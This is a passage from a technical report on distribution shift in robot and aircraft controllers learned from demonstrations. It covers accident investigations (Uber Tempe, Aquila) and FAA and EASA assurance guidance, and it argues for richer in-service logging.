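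The guarantee assumes that the function is correct and that the machine moves deterministically, and both assumptions exclude sources of shift covered in this report. If the cart's recordings had come from the nominal model, $G$ would accept every state up to 1, because the cart can always return in that model. A steady outward push of 0.1 moves the true boundary from 0.83 to 0.67, and unbounded random pushes leave no state from which the cart can certainly stay. Kang and colleagues leave the combination with imitation learning to future work.

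*Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) identifies a related assumption in imitation learning, that unfamiliar states come from the policy's own error. According to its short survey, this holds for expert relabelling, noise during demonstrations, human interventions, runtime monitors and Latent Policy Barrier. The last of these steers a robot back when its current view no longer resembles the demonstrations. The robot in the paper instead leaves its data because a separate controller moves it out of a person's way. The steering method relies on a learned model of how the robot's view changes, so in the paper that model is trained on states from such evasive movements.

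### Two accident investigations

Official investigations sometimes identify a source, if the machine recorded the relevant data. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it did not predict her path correctly. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

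The investigators could trace the software's part because the car had logged its intermediate estimates as well as its motion. They found a fault in how the car estimated the state of its surroundings, which falls mostly outside the four sources.

A disturbance is easier to recognise in the loss of Aquila, a solar-powered drone that Facebook was testing. Its wing broke shortly before landing in June 2016, and the NTSB attributed this to gusts that took the drone beyond its permitted airspeed. Finding out whether a different autopilot would have kept the speed down would take a rerun with the same gusts.

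The two investigations show that investigators can identify a perception fault or a gust, but no one can separate policy error from the other three sources using these two records. Neither investigation concerned a feedback policy cloned from demonstrations.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities focus on the conditions in which a learned component may operate. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires developers to consider the full range of operating conditions over a product's life. If conditions later move outside that range, the aircraft's ordinary safety programme deals with the change. That programme also includes monitoring in service, and each retrained version of the component needs its own safety assurance.

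The roadmap does not distinguish the four sources. It acknowledges that engineers may be unable to identify a learned component's abnormal behaviour in advance, which undermines the standard analysis of how parts fail. It also lists open questions about runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a backup, including why the backup should not always be in control if its safety is guaranteed.

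The FAA distinguishes components that stay fixed in service from components that continue to learn, and expects assurance methods for the second kind to take longer. A cloned policy is clearly fixed, but an adaptive layer is harder to classify because its force estimate changes in flight while the rule that produces it stays the same.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach. In a 2026 paper for an international meeting of aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes representative data, robustness tests and performance monitoring. Representative data should cover the starting states, and robustness tests should include disturbances, so the evidence relates to several sources of shift. But the categories are based on type of work, and none covers identifying which source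 caused a given departure.

Regulators are still developing detailed binding rules. EASA has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, was due in 2026. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about how a whole system operates into evidence about its learned part. In the US, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in learned models and more research on real-time monitoring.

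A monitoring requirement for a feedback controller could, with little extra work, specify a log of states, inputs, raw force estimates and the policy's version. Investigators could use this log to compute the residuals and, if the expert is a program, the policy errors too. They could compute neither from a log that records only whether the aircraft stayed within its limits.
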